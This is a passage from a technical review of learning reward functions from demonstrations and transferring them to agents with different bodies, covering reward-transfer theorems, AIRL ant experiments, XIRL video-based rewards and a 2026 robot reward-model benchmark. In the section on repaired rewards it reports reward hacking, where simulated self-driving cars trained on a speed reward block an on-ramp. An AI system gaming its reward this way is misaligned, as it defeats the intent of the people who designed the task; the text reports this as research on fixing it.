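They illustrate the problem with a grid in which the scored agent slips. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The successor always goes where it intends. Suppose the true reward is 1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. A misleading reward could give −1 for a straight move to the right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. The slippery agent still averages (−1 + 2 +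 2)/3 = 1 when it tries to go right, so the misleading reward predicts its behavior perfectly. But the successor never moves diagonally, so it gets −1 for going right and 1 for going left, and it learns to go left.

### When a similar body is safe

These theorems cover every reward that fits, including the one that gives 1,000 for a crossing and −990 for a fall. An observer who can rule out such extremes can conclude more. Suppose she knows that the rewards for crossing the ledge and for falling both lie between 0 and 10. Then the path is at least as good as the ledge for any successor that falls between 40 and 60 percent of the time, whatever the two rewards are. Outside that range, the better route depends on the individual rewards, which she can't observe.

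If a guarantee holds for every reward in some set, and the true reward has a 95 percent chance of being in that set, she can be at least 95 percent confident in the result. Skalse and Abate note that the learning program must also choose its reward from that set.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that a reward learned from one expert can transfer approximately to similar dynamics. They consider rewards that depend only on the state and the action. This rules out S′-redistribution, so Theorems 52 and 53 do not apply, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. But shaping averaged over the scored agent's dynamics is still possible.

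The possible shaping terms form something like a flat plane in the space of all rewards. Each term includes an average over next states, so the plane tilts when the dynamics change. An error in the learned reward does not affect the scored agent's behavior if it lies in that agent's plane. The same error is harmless to the successor if it also lies in the successor's plane, and nearly harmless if the two planes are almost parallel and the error is not too large.

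Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the tilt by the largest principal angle, θ, which extends the idea of an angle between planes to more dimensions. If the learned reward fits the expert's behavior perfectly, the successor loses at most

2D² sin²θ / η.

Here D is the greatest distance between any two rewards under consideration, and η depends on how much weight the model places on variety in the agent's actions. If the fit is imperfect, the fitting error can set a higher limit. For one common version of the model, the constant that multiplies this error can grow exponentially with how far ahead the agent plans.

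Similar dynamics have a small angle θ, but they may have to be very similar for the general bound to be useful. The sine of θ is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the square root of the ratio of states to actions, times the size of the change in dynamics. In a grid with 100 squares, four possible moves and a discount of 0.9, this is 45 times the size of the change. Since a sine can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative unless the change is below about 0.02. An engineer who knows both sets of dynamics can calculate the angle directly, and it may be smaller than the bound suggests.

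Several assumptions explain why this result is more encouraging than Theorem 53:

- **The form of the reward.** Rewards that depend only on the state and the action leave no room for redistribution.
- **A limit on its size.** A finite D prevents unlimited multiples of an unobservable reward from being added.
- **An absolute measure of loss.** STARC metrics scale all rewards to the same size, so an error that costs the successor very little can still count as large if little was at stake.
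- **An agent that wavers.** The proof requires the agent to take every action sometimes and to have some chance of visiting every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult for agents that always choose the best action, unless there are further restrictions on the reward.

The results also consistently show that we shouldn't expect exact transfer. Earlier work by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that a reward learned from one expert can't transfer exactly to all nearby dynamics unless the class of possible rewards is narrower.

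Whether a reward depends only on the state and the action can depend on how someone defines the states. If a whole trip along the ledge is one move, the porter's pay also depends on the outcome of that move. If standing at the door is a separate state, he gets his 10 for handing over the box there, so the reward depends only on the state and the action. But shaping then makes the reward ambiguous again, because the observer can't tell whether he gets 10 at the door or 5 for setting out along the ledge.

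Sometimes an agent's behavior reveals almost nothing about its reward. In one of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, an agent moves between two states, but its actions have no effect on where it goes. The agent is rewarded for being in one of the states, but the opposite reward also fits its behavior perfectly. If a second agent can control its movements and learns the opposite reward from this behavior, it will avoid the state it should seek.

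Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same limit in terms of information. They calculate how much the agent's best policy would change if the reward changed in a particular way. If the policy would not change, no number of demonstrations can reveal that part of the reward. The same calculation for the successor shows whether the missing part affects its behavior. For example, a successor that falls half the time, like the porter, behaves the same whether the reward gives 10 at the door or 5 for setting out, but one that never falls behaves differently under the two rewards.

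### Matching where the expert went

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, prove a bound that might seem to contradict Theorem 53. They compare a learner whose expert has different dynamics with one whose expert has the same dynamics as the learner. The difference in their performance is at most

γRₘₐₓd / (1 − γ)²,

where Rₘₐₓ is the largest size of the true reward in any state. To find d, take each action in each state, add up the differences between the two agents' probabilities for every next state, and use the largest total. As the dynamics become more alike, the bound approaches zero.

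But this bound applies to the policy the learner ends up with, not to what happens when someone uses a finished reward in another body. The learner receives a record of how often the expert visited each state and looks for a reward that leads it to visit those states equally often with its own dynamics. Viano and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the state, so a learner that matches the expert's visits earns exactly as much as the expert did. Its only loss is whatever more its own body could have earned, which is small when the two agents have similar dynamics.

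The learner must also be able to match those visits, which a wheeled robot could not do if the expert often climbed stairs. Viano and colleagues conclude that a finished reward learned in another environment is not guaranteed to produce good performance in the learner's environment if the expert's dynamics are unknown.

In their example, matching the expert holds back a more able learner. One action leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the other leads to a bad state, which gives −1. The expert always tries to reach the good state but sometimes slips into the bad one, while the learner never slips. If the expert slips 10 percent of the time, the learner has to choose the bad state 10 percent of the time to match it, and it learns a reward that makes it do so. With a discount of 0.9, the learner earns 7.2 instead of the 9 it could have earned. The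 general bound on this loss guarantees nothing here, because it is 18, the entire difference between the best and worst policies.

Viano and colleagues address this by training the learner against an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. In the example, the opponent's moves can explain the expert's visits to the bad state, so the learner can choose the good state every time. The loss disappears if the opponent takes control exactly as often as the expert slips.

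Viano and colleagues also tested the method in simulated grids where up to 20 percent of the expert's moves were random. As the difference in dynamics grew, the standard method did worse, while the new method performed much closer to an agent that knew the true reward. When the expert made few random moves, the new method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one. The new method also requires choosing how often the opponent takes control, and they found that a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics helps with that choice.

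## What happens when a new agent is trained on a reward learned from an old one?

The proof that a learned reward can fail in another body covers every reward that fits the behavior, including absurd ones. But a learning program produces only one reward, which researchers can test directly. They freeze it, train a new agent on it from scratch and measure how much true reward the agent collects. They run these tests in simulators, where they know the true reward and can hide it from the learning program.

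A new agent can do badly because the reward encodes the old agent's abilities. For example, the porter's falls turn into a penalty on ledges, and more recordings of him would not help. A new agent can also do badly because the data have gaps. If every recorded trip ends in a delivery, a neural network may happen to give dropped boxes a high reward, but a few recordings of dropped boxes would fix this.

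Training a new agent with the original body helps to tell these causes apart. If that agent fails, encoded ability is probably not the reason, because a reward that fits the old agent's behavior exactly is safe for a successor with the same body. If only a successor with a different body fails, the reason may be encoded ability or gaps in the data, because an agent with a new body gets into situations that the old agent never did.

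### Restricting the reward to states

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, trains two programs against each other. A policy learns to behave like the expert, while a discriminator learns to tell the policy's actions from the expert's. The discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert has the form

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)),

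where f is a learned function. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can do no better than one half, which means that f(s, a) = log π(a | s). For the porter who takes the path 73 percent of the time, f is −0.31 for the path and −1.31 for the ledge. The difference of 1 is the difference between their advantages, so a successor trained on f will favor the path even if it never falls.

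To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split f into a reward g and a shaping term built from a second function h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

They keep g and discard h after training. Because g depends only on the state, it can't directly reward the expert's choice of action. They show that if the environment has no randomness and the true reward also depends only on the state, g equals the true reward and h equals the expert's value function, each up to a constant. In that case, discarding h removes the expert's expected future reward, which depends on its abilities.

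They call a learned reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in question. Their main theorem gives conditions under which a state-only reward is disentangled for all dynamics:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward reproduces the optimal policy exactly in the training environment.
- The dynamics link all the states. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

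The proof starts from the fact that any other reward with the same optimal policy differs from the true one by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), for some potential Φ. If both rewards depend only on the state, this difference can't vary with the action. Fu and colleagues conclude that all the states reachable from s in one step have the same potential. Because all the states are linked, they all have the same potential, so the two rewards differ only by a constant.

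This argument works if each action has one certain result. If results are random, only the average potential has to be the same for each action, and a state-only reward can still reflect the porter's tendency to fall. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the reward, passing a milestone on the path adds 5, and a delivery adds nothing. The path is worth 5 − 6 = −1 and the ledge is worth −2. The porter prefers the path by 1, so this reward fits his behavior perfectly. A successor that never falls gets the same −1 and −2, so it stays on the path too.

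Such rewards become harder to construct when there are more actions to observe. Fu and colleagues tested their method on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions. Comparing the actions in each state gives 3 conditions on the potentials, or 48 conditions on 16 numbers, and normally only constant potentials satisfy them all. The version of the method that learned a reward from states alone recovered the true reward, which produced optimal behavior under new dynamics. The version that also used actions recovered a shaped advantage, which did only slightly better than random choice under the new dynamics.

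This small experiment is good evidence that a learned reward can encode the abilities of the agent it was learned from. It has only 64 state-action pairs, so gaps in the data are unlikely to explain the result, and Fu and colleagues could see that the learned reward was an advantage function.

### An ant with two disabled legs

For a harder test, Fu and colleagues used a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. They learned a reward from an ant that ran well. Then they shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the frozen reward. The original ant runs sideways, but the disabled ant has to turn to face forward and crawl with its hind legs, so copying the old gait would not work.

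Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test with their own method added. The table gives the average true reward over five runs in each experiment.

| What the disabled ant received | Original test | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 | 432.7 |
| AIRL reward, states only | 130.3 | 175.5 |
| AIRL reward, states and actions | −41.4 | 46.1 |
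| Reward from the later method, states and actions | not tested | 348.4 |
| Reward from an older adversarial method, states only | −43.4 | not tested |
| Reward from the older method, states and actions | −44.8 | not tested |
| Policy copied from the original ant | −58.8 | not tested |

The AIRL reward that used actions worked well for the ordinary ant but failed in the original test, where the ant had disabled legs. On the ordinary ant, Fu and colleagues found that it scored 1,239 and the state-only version scored 1,089. With the legs disabled, the state-only version scored higher. This result would be expected if the reward that used actions had encoded which movements suited four working legs.

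Gaps in the data could also contribute. Crawling involves positions and combinations of forces that never occur in running, and a reward with more inputs has more untested combinations where its values can be arbitrary. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could first train a new four-legged ant on each frozen reward, then add demonstrations by four-legged ants that start in the positions where the disabled ant spends its time. If the reward with actions then worked for the disabled ant, gaps in the data were the problem, but if it still failed, encoded ability would be the better explanation.

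Agents trained on the state-only reward did much better, but in both experiments they scored only about 41 percent as high as agents trained on the true reward. Qureshi and colleagues attribute this to a missing penalty. The true reward for running penalizes large forces, and a state-only reward can't represent that penalty because it depends on the action. The ants trained without it moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. The theorem's first condition therefore fails in this task, and restricting the reward to remove the expert's abilities also removed the expert's preference for avoiding large forces.

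State-only rewards also did poorly when the body stayed the same, so the legs were not the main cause of that loss. In tests by Qureshi and colleagues, the state-only version scored 271 on the ordinary ant, compared with 646 for the version with actions and 935 for the expert.

Their own method let the reward depend on actions and reached 81 percent of the expert's score on the disabled ant. It uses empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next, as the potential in the shaping term. It also trains the policy to increase empowerment, which is meant to keep it from copying the demonstrations too closely. The theory doesn't guarantee that such a reward will transfer. Fu and colleagues proved that, when the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that works under all dynamics must also depend only on the state. But an engineer usually needs a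 reward for only a few particular bodies, and the action-based reward worked well for the disabled ant.

In another test, Fu and colleagues changed the environment instead of the body, moving the opening in a maze from one side to the other. Agents trained on the state-only reward scored −8.8, almost as good as the −8.5 with the true reward. Those trained on the version with actions scored −31.2, because it encouraged them to take the old route, which a wall now blocked.

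### A better scored agent and a worse reward

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, varied the skill of the scored agent but kept the body and environment the same. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. As in the method of Christiano and colleagues, the agent trained on a reward that was continually updated from comparisons of short clips. The scorer, a program, compared the clips by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to their true rewards.

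McKinney and colleagues used 2,000 comparisons in every run but varied the scored agent's training from 1 million to 8 million steps. They ran the whole process ten times for each amount of training. They then froze each learned reward and trained five new agents on it from random starting points, using the same learning algorithm.

With more training, the scored agent earned more true reward, but the new agents earned less. Someone who looked only at the scored agent's results would have picked the worst reward for training a new agent.

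McKinney and colleagues suggest that the better agent supplied less informative data. The clips from a run with 8 million steps mostly showed good running, while those from a run with 1 million steps covered a wider range. The program collected about 40 comparisons in each of 50 rounds, and between rounds the agent trained for 20,000 steps in the shortest runs and 160,000 in the longest. An agent that trains longer between rounds gets through its clumsy phase in fewer rounds, so fewer clips show it. The resulting reward may separate good running from excellent running but give little guidance to a new agent that is still falling over.

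The scored agent's skill affected the reward here by shaping which clips existed, not by being recorded as value. The new agents had the same body as the old one, and the scorer added up true rewards without considering what the agent could do. This explanation is still a hypothesis. An experimenter could test it by replacing some of the skilled agent's clips with clips from its early training, keeping the total at 2,000. If the new agents then learned to run, the problem was the original clips' coverage.

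The gradual decline seen in HalfCheetah did not appear in a simple grid of 100 squares with a reward in one corner. More training for the scored agent eventually made the learned reward less similar to the true one, but it did not noticeably hurt new agents. McKinney and colleagues suggest this is because the scored agent in such a small world either finds the best policy in every round or explores too little for reward learning to work at all.

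Another grid had two rooms joined by a narrow opening, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. Scored agents rarely visited the outer room, so the network's values there were almost arbitrary, and some were higher than any in the inner room. Some new agents trained on a single network's reward did much better than the scored agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, the falsely high values shrank, and every new agent did at least as well as the agent it replaced. Averaging doesn't change the scored agent's abilities, so this improvement suggests that the failures came from poor coverage of the outer room.

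### The same arm with more distant targets

A state-only reward can have gaps too. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this with a point that moves across a plane to a goal in the center. They gave AIRL four demonstrations that together formed an X, and it learned high rewards along the arms and low rewards everywhere else. New agents that started between the arms had little to guide them.

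AIRL learns a reward that separates the expert's behavior from other behavior. Szot and colleagues instead adjust the reward so that a policy trained on it chooses the same actions as the expert. The policy explores while it trains, so the reward also has to guide it usefully in places the expert never visited. In the moving-point example, the learned reward was shaped like a smooth bowl centered on the goal. Agents trained on it for 5 million steps from new starting points ended at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.53 for agents trained on AIRL's reward.

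But after 15 million steps, agents trained on AIRL's reward got to within 0.08 of the goal. The reward had been highest near the goal all along, and the agents needed more time to find it. A failed retraining can therefore mean that the reward favors the wrong behavior, or that it favors the right behavior but makes it hard to learn. Training for longer is an easy way to check which is true.

Szot and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. In the demonstrations, targets lay within a cube with sides of 0.2 meters. The new method and AIRL both produced rewards that trained new agents almost perfectly on targets in that cube. When the cube's sides grew to 0.55 meters, the success rate was 76 percent for the new method and 34 percent for AIRL. The arm stayed the same and AIRL's reward worked near the demonstrated targets, so the drop seems to come from the lack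 of distant targets in the demonstrations. Adding demonstrations with more distant targets would test this.

### What the learned reward responds to

Researchers can also examine the learned reward directly. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward from recordings of an expert. They then measured which parts of each image affected the prediction, and tested their guesses on hand-altered images.

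In one grid world, the agent earned a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal block, which it then covered. The learned reward network instead gave 0 if a goal block was visible after the move and 1 if it was not. When Michaud and colleagues deleted the block from the image, the network gave close to 1, even though the agent had not reached the goal. In the Atari game Seaquest, the network relied on the score display. In Breakout, it tracked the ball instead, because the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful.

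These errors can't be the expert's abilities encoded in the reward, because the networks learned from true reward labels and did not have to infer anything about what the expert could do. The recordings never included a missing goal or a hidden score, and such scenes would have exposed the networks' false rules.

The errors also did less damage than they might seem to. In a version of the grid with two goals, the network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for anything else. These values are wrong but correctly ordered, and agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. When the Seaquest score was hidden, the learned reward became much noisier, but a new agent trained on it still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out, however, that an object that deleted all the goal blocks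 would attract an agent trained on the grid reward. Inspecting a reward can show that it uses the wrong cue, but researchers still need to train a new agent on it to find out whether that matters in a given environment.

### Retraining on repaired rewards

Retraining does not always go badly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that starts with a human-written reward and learns a correction to it from comparisons. In one task, the written reward favors high average speed on a highway, and the self-driving cars trained on it block an on-ramp so that nobody can merge. The method compares such behavior with that of a reference policy, which may be mediocre, and mostly lowers the reward for behavior the scorer rejects.

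Prompted by McKinney and colleagues' results, researchers froze the repaired rewards and used them to train new agents with different random seeds. The new agents performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin treatment, with three seeds tested in each.

This fits the coverage explanation, because the reference policy adds a different kind of behavior to every round of comparisons. But the written reward also gives sensible values to much of what the comparisons never covered, so either might explain the success. The tasks may also have been less prone to the problem than HalfCheetah. Training new agents in the same three simulations on rewards learned entirely from comparisons would help settle this.

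Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained the new agents for longer than the agents used during the repair. The longer training did not hurt results in traffic control and improved them in the pandemic simulation, but in insulin treatment the agents eventually got worse. The simulated patient and the available doses had not changed, so a change of body can't explain the decline. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new agent for about as many steps as the agents used during the repair, which limits how far it can safely go beyond the agents whose behavior shaped the reward.

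## Do rewards learned from videos of one body work for a robot with another?

The reward for the ant with disabled legs came from a simulator's record of exact positions and forces. Nobody has such a record of a person folding a shirt, but there are plenty of videos of it, and roboticists would like to learn rewards from them. A video doesn't include the commands that moved the demonstrator's body, so a reward learned from it can't directly favor those commands. But the video does show what that body could do. A person putting five pens in a cup will probably scoop up all five, while a robot with a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one at a time. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) give this example in *XIRL*, which describes a way to learn a reward from videos of several bodies and use it to train a different one.

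### How XIRL works

XIRL is short for cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning. It starts by training an encoder, a neural network that turns each video frame into a list of 32 numbers called an embedding. Two frames should have similar embeddings if they show the same stage of the task, whichever body is doing it. Nobody tells the program which frames match. It learns to match them by a method called temporal cycle-consistency:

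1. Pick a frame from one video, say frame 30 of a video in which a stick pushes some blocks.
2. Compare it with every frame of another video, perhaps one of a gripper, and take a weighted average of that video's embeddings. A frame at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²), so the closest frames count most.
3. Compare this average with every frame of the first video in the same way, and work out which frame number it matches on average.
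4. Penalize the encoder by the square of the difference between that number and 30. If the round trip ends at frame 24, the penalty is 36.

Training adjusts the encoder until these penalties are small across many pairs of videos. If the encoder mainly recorded the agent's shape, the penalties would be large, because every frame of the gripper's video would look about equally unlike the stick and the return trip could end at any frame. Recording how many blocks have reached their destination makes the penalties smaller, because that number changes over time in both videos.

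The program then averages the embeddings of the last frames of all the videos to get a goal embedding, g. If φ(s) is the embedding of an image of state s, the reward is

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ,

where κ is a constant that keeps the numbers in a convenient range. The reward is highest when the scene looks like a finished task. Finally, the program freezes the encoder and trains a new agent on this reward. The agent doesn't have to follow any particular video.

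### Sweeping with four bodies

Zakka and colleagues tested the method in X-MAGICAL, a flat simulated world where an agent has to push three blocks into a target zone. The true reward is the fraction of blocks in the zone. Three of the agents are sticks that differ only in length, and the fourth is a round gripper with two arms that open and close. The researchers trained each agent on the true reward and recorded 1,000 successful demonstrations from each. The demonstrations averaged 48.0 steps for the long stick, 59.9 for the medium stick, 81.7 for the short stick and 110.8 for the gripper. The long stick can sweep up all three blocks at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move them one at a time.

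In the main test, Zakka and colleagues trained the encoder on three of the bodies and used the resulting reward to train the fourth. They did this for each body in turn, with five runs each. The new bodies learned much better from this reward than from those of several other methods, and at least as quickly as from the true reward. This is plausible because the true reward gives an agent nothing until a block enters the zone, while the learned reward can guide it before then.

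The method also worked with videos of people pushing an object across a table. A simulated robot arm learned the same task from the resulting reward, and learned it faster than from the task's own reward. Zakka and colleagues had not yet trained a physical robot this way.

### Pace, progress and endpoint

Demonstrators' abilities can affect an XIRL reward through how fast they worked, which states they passed through and where they ended up, even though the reward can't directly favor their actions.

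Pace matters most to methods that match frames by time. LIFS, one of the methods that XIRL outperformed, assumes that all bodies work at the same rate. But by step 48, the average long stick has finished and the average gripper is less than halfway through. Matching their frames at that step would teach the encoder to treat a finished task and one less than half done as the same. XIRL avoids this by matching frames on what they show.

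The demonstrators' pace may still affect the reward, because XIRL measures its matching errors in frames. If the demonstrators spend many frames on one stage, the encoder has to tell many frames apart, so that stage may account for a larger share of the distance to the goal. An agent with a different body might then get too much reward for a stage that is easy for it.

The states that count as progress depend on the routes the demonstrators could take. Suppose an encoder learns to estimate distance to a goal from videos of porters, who all take a path because they would fall off the ledge. Each step's reward is minus the estimated distance after it. The path takes six steps, with distances of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so a porter loses 15 units of reward in total. A successor that never falls could reach the goal in two steps along the ledge. But the videos never show anyone on the ledge, so the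 distance the encoder assigns to its midpoint is largely arbitrary. If that distance is more than 15, the successor will take the path. The porters' inability to cross the ledge affects the reward here by keeping the ledge out of the videos, not by adding a penalty for falling.

This can happen because XIRL rewards the agent at every step for how close to the goal it looks, whereas potential shaping would reward the change in closeness. Adding videos of a sure-footed porter would probably help, since the encoder would learn that the ledge also leads to the goal.

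People can do the same task in very different ways, even with their own hands. Zakka and colleagues filmed nine ways of moving five pens into one cup and then into another, including with bare hands, ski gloves, tweezers and clamps. A hand using all five fingers could move all the pens at once and took 10.8 seconds on average, compared with 38.1 seconds for the clamps. The researchers trained an encoder on these videos, and the resulting reward was about half as high for leaving the pens in the first cup as for finishing the task. They did not train a robot on this reward, so the result shows only that it gave sensible values to the videos they examined.

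### When some demonstrators fail

The endpoint causes no trouble in XIRL's own tests because Zakka and colleagues threw out any demonstration that failed, so every video ends with the task complete. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) studied what happens without this filter. They added random actions to the behavior of skilled agents in the sweeping task and collected the same number of videos for each count of blocks delivered.

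They point out that the average of the last frames is no longer a reliable goal. Suppose the embedding were just the number of blocks in the zone. If equal numbers of videos ended with 0, 1, 2 and 3 blocks there, the average would be 1.5. A state with one or two blocks would then be closer to the goal than a state with all three, so a successor would get more reward by leaving the job unfinished, however able it was.

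Mattson and colleagues also found that XIRL failed on the mixed videos even though the goal was correct. They trained the encoder on 200 videos each of the gripper, the long stick and the short stick, and calculated the goal by averaging real examples of the finished task. A medium stick trained on the resulting reward could not get a single block near the zone.

The researchers think the problem comes from how frames are matched, which treats the end of a failed video as the same stage as the end of a successful one. The learned reward rose sharply at the end of a failed video, which supports this explanation. The demonstrators' failures therefore seem to have changed which states the reward scored as finished, even though the researchers had supplied the right goal.

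They then tried three ways of using human feedback to fix this. X-RLHF learns a reward directly by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to pairs of videos, which may show different bodies. XIRL-Buckets sorts videos into groups by quality and matches frames only within a group, so it rarely compares a failure with a success. XTriplets learns the encoder from rankings of three videos at a time. For all three, a program generated the feedback from the true reward. The table shows how often each learned reward ranked pairs of new medium-stick videos correctly, and how well a medium stick learned from it.

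| Method | Feedback | Pairs ranked correctly | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful videos only | None | 84% | Delivered all three blocks quickly |
| XIRL, mixed videos | None | 75% | Failed completely |
| X-RLHF | 5,000 comparisons | 85% | Good, but below XIRL on successful videos |
| XIRL-Buckets | About 600 ratings | 71% | Slightly below X-RLHF |
| XTriplets | Many more triplets than X-RLHF had comparisons | 67% | Poor |

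How accurately a reward ranks finished videos evidently doesn't determine how well it trains an agent. XIRL-Buckets ranked videos less accurately than XIRL did with mixed videos, but its reward trained a far better agent. X-RLHF ranked videos most accurately, but its agents tried to push as many blocks as possible into the zone at once, and its reward gave little for anything after the second block.

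The long stick does the task in a single push, so its ability may have affected this reward. The way the program compared videos could have contributed. It preferred the video with the higher average true reward per step, which depends on how many blocks arrive and how early in the video they do. A body that can deliver all three blocks together may therefore score higher than one that delivers them gradually, even if both finish. Mattson and colleagues do not test this explanation, but someone could by leaving out the long stick's videos or by comparing only the final number of blocks.

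### Outcomes that only one body can reach

Neither experiment tests an important case, in which the successor can reach a better outcome than any of the demonstrators. In Zakka and colleagues' benchmark, the long stick is faster than the gripper, but both can deliver all three blocks. The failures that Mattson and colleagues studied came from random actions, and the same bodies could succeed without them. The results show that a reward can transfer between bodies that reach the same outcome in different ways.

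Suppose one of the three blocks were too heavy for the sticks but not for the gripper. The sticks' best videos would all end with two blocks in the zone and the heavy one outside it. XIRL would average those last frames to get its goal, so a gripper that moved the heavy block into the zone would make the scene look less like the goal. Keeping only the videos that end with all three blocks in the zone would not help, because there would be none. An engineer could supply a picture of all three blocks in the zone, but then the goal would not come from the demonstrations.

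A benchmark could include this case by giving some demonstrators tasks that their bodies can only partly complete, which is similar to choosing demonstrators of varying ability. It would then have to measure whether the successor completes the whole task or stops where the demonstrators did.

### Scoring a different robot in 2026

More recent reward models for robots can score many tasks from a video and a written instruction. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of these models without examples of the tasks, and another group of models with one example per task. The benchmark has 15 simulated and 20 real tasks, such as folding clothes, hanging mugs and making toast. People controlled all the robots with handheld virtual-reality controllers, and some recordings include deliberate mistakes.

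To test a change of body, Liu and colleagues kept the tasks the same but replaced the robot. In simulation they replaced a two-armed ARX robot with a pair of UR5e arms. In the real world they replaced an AgiBot Genie02 with an ARX robot. They did not retrain the models for the new robots. The following measures are the most useful here, all multiplied by 100:

- **Success** is how often a successful video gets a higher final score than a failed video of the same task. Guessing would give about 50.
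- **Instruction** is how often a successful video gets a larger increase in score under its real instruction than under any of several altered ones, which might name the wrong object or action.
- **Progress** is the rank correlation between a model's scores and the time in a successful video. It is 100 if the score rises throughout.
- **Memory** is the same correlation for tasks in which similar scenes recur, so that a model has to keep track of what the robot has already done.

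The table gives the score for the original robots first, then the score for the new ones. It averages the simulated and real tests equally. The last two models had one example of each task.

| Model | Success | Instruction | Progress | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 90.0 → 91.5 | 69.5 → 68.4 | 94.2 → 93.4 | 90.5 → 81.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 → 90.3 | 46.7 → 38.4 | 98.5 → 98.6 | 89.8 → 78.0 |
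| RoboMeter-4B | 81.3 → 85.4 | 29.3 → 28.6 | 86.1 → 86.8 | 2.4 → −7.6 |
| RynnValue-4B | 82.1 → 79.7 | 56.0 → 57.6 | 73.2 → 77.9 | −23.9 → −23.2 |
| ProcVLM-2B | 83.0 → 84.0 | 51.4 → 45.4 | 91.4 → 86.4 | 24.0 → 14.9 |
| Robo-Dopamine-8B 2.0 | 86.4 → 87.0 | 1.2 → 2.9 | 93.1 → 91.8 | 18.8 → −4.3 |

Changing the robot had little effect on how well the models recognized success, and usually little effect on their progress scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that Flora and RynnValue transfer well because they were trained on many kinds of robot. The progress score fell by 5 points for ProcVLM, which had adapted to one demonstration by the original robot. Memory scores fell the most, by about 9 points for Flora and 12 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

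The same pattern appears when only the arms change, from ARX to UR5e. Across 13 simulated tasks, Flora's average progress score went from 92.7 to 92.4, and GPT-6.1 Sol's went from 98.2 to 98.5. On the two simulated memory tasks, Flora's average fell from 87.5 to 73.9, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 93.4 to 83.7.

These are good results for reward models, but the progress score measures only whether a model's scores are in the right order, not whether the model has the pace right. RynnValue, for example, estimates the time between two stages of a task. A model like this could greatly overestimate how long a new robot needs and still get a perfect progress score.

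Another test showed a cruder dependence on time. The researchers played successful videos forward and then backward, so the robot appeared to undo its work. The score a model gives the video should rise in the first half and fall in the second. TOPReward-32B, which had a progress score of 93.6 with the original robots, got only 25.3 on this test. The score it gave tended to rise as the video went on, even when the task was going backward.

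The order in which a robot does the steps of a task also affects the credit it gets. When a robot laid out a tea set, Robo-Dopamine 2.0 gave much more credit for placing a cup last than for placing it first, although both orders were valid. This could matter for a successor robot whose body makes a different order more convenient. Liu and colleagues compared only orders carried out by people controlling robots, so they did not test whether a change of body causes such errors.

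All of the robots in the benchmark could complete the tasks, so the benchmark also leaves out outcomes that only one body can reach. It tests how models score videos, but not how robots behave after training on those scores. The difference matters because a reward can rank videos well and still train an agent badly, as Mattson and colleagues' results show.

### From a hand with fingers to a single arm

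In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained agents with new bodies, using a reward that a language model wrote as code rather than one learned from video. The language model used a graph of which quantities affect success. The possible quantities included an object's position, its speed and the force of contact.

To build the graph, the researchers varied the weights of these quantities in the rewards for 20 tasks performed by simulated robot hands with many joints. They trained agents on the resulting rewards and recorded how well each one did. They combined these results with detailed recordings of the agents' movements to estimate which quantities cause success and which merely accompany it. They then gave the language model the graph and told it to leave out anything that did not lead to success.

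Yang and colleagues then used the graph to write rewards for single robot arms in a different simulator. The language model left out quantities the arms lacked, such as those about fingers. Agents trained on these rewards picked up a cube in 64 percent of attempts, opened a cabinet door in 89 percent and turned a faucet in 80 percent. Another method, Eureka, needed up to six rounds of testing and revising its rewards to reach similar results.

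A reward based on a faucet's angle has an advantage over one based on finger positions, because any body that can turn the faucet can use it. But the hand's abilities could still affect the graph, because the estimates of what causes success came from agents with hands. The language model used the strengths of those effects to help set the weights in the new reward. For example, firm contact might matter more for a hand that has to keep hold of an object than for an arm that can push it.

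The experiment doesn't show how much this matters. Building a second graph from single-arm agents and using it to write rewards for the same three tasks would show whether the 64 percent success rate with the cube is due to the change of body or just the difficulty of the task. The researchers also chose tasks whose important quantities were already in the graph, so an arm with a useful ability that the hand lacked would be a harder test.

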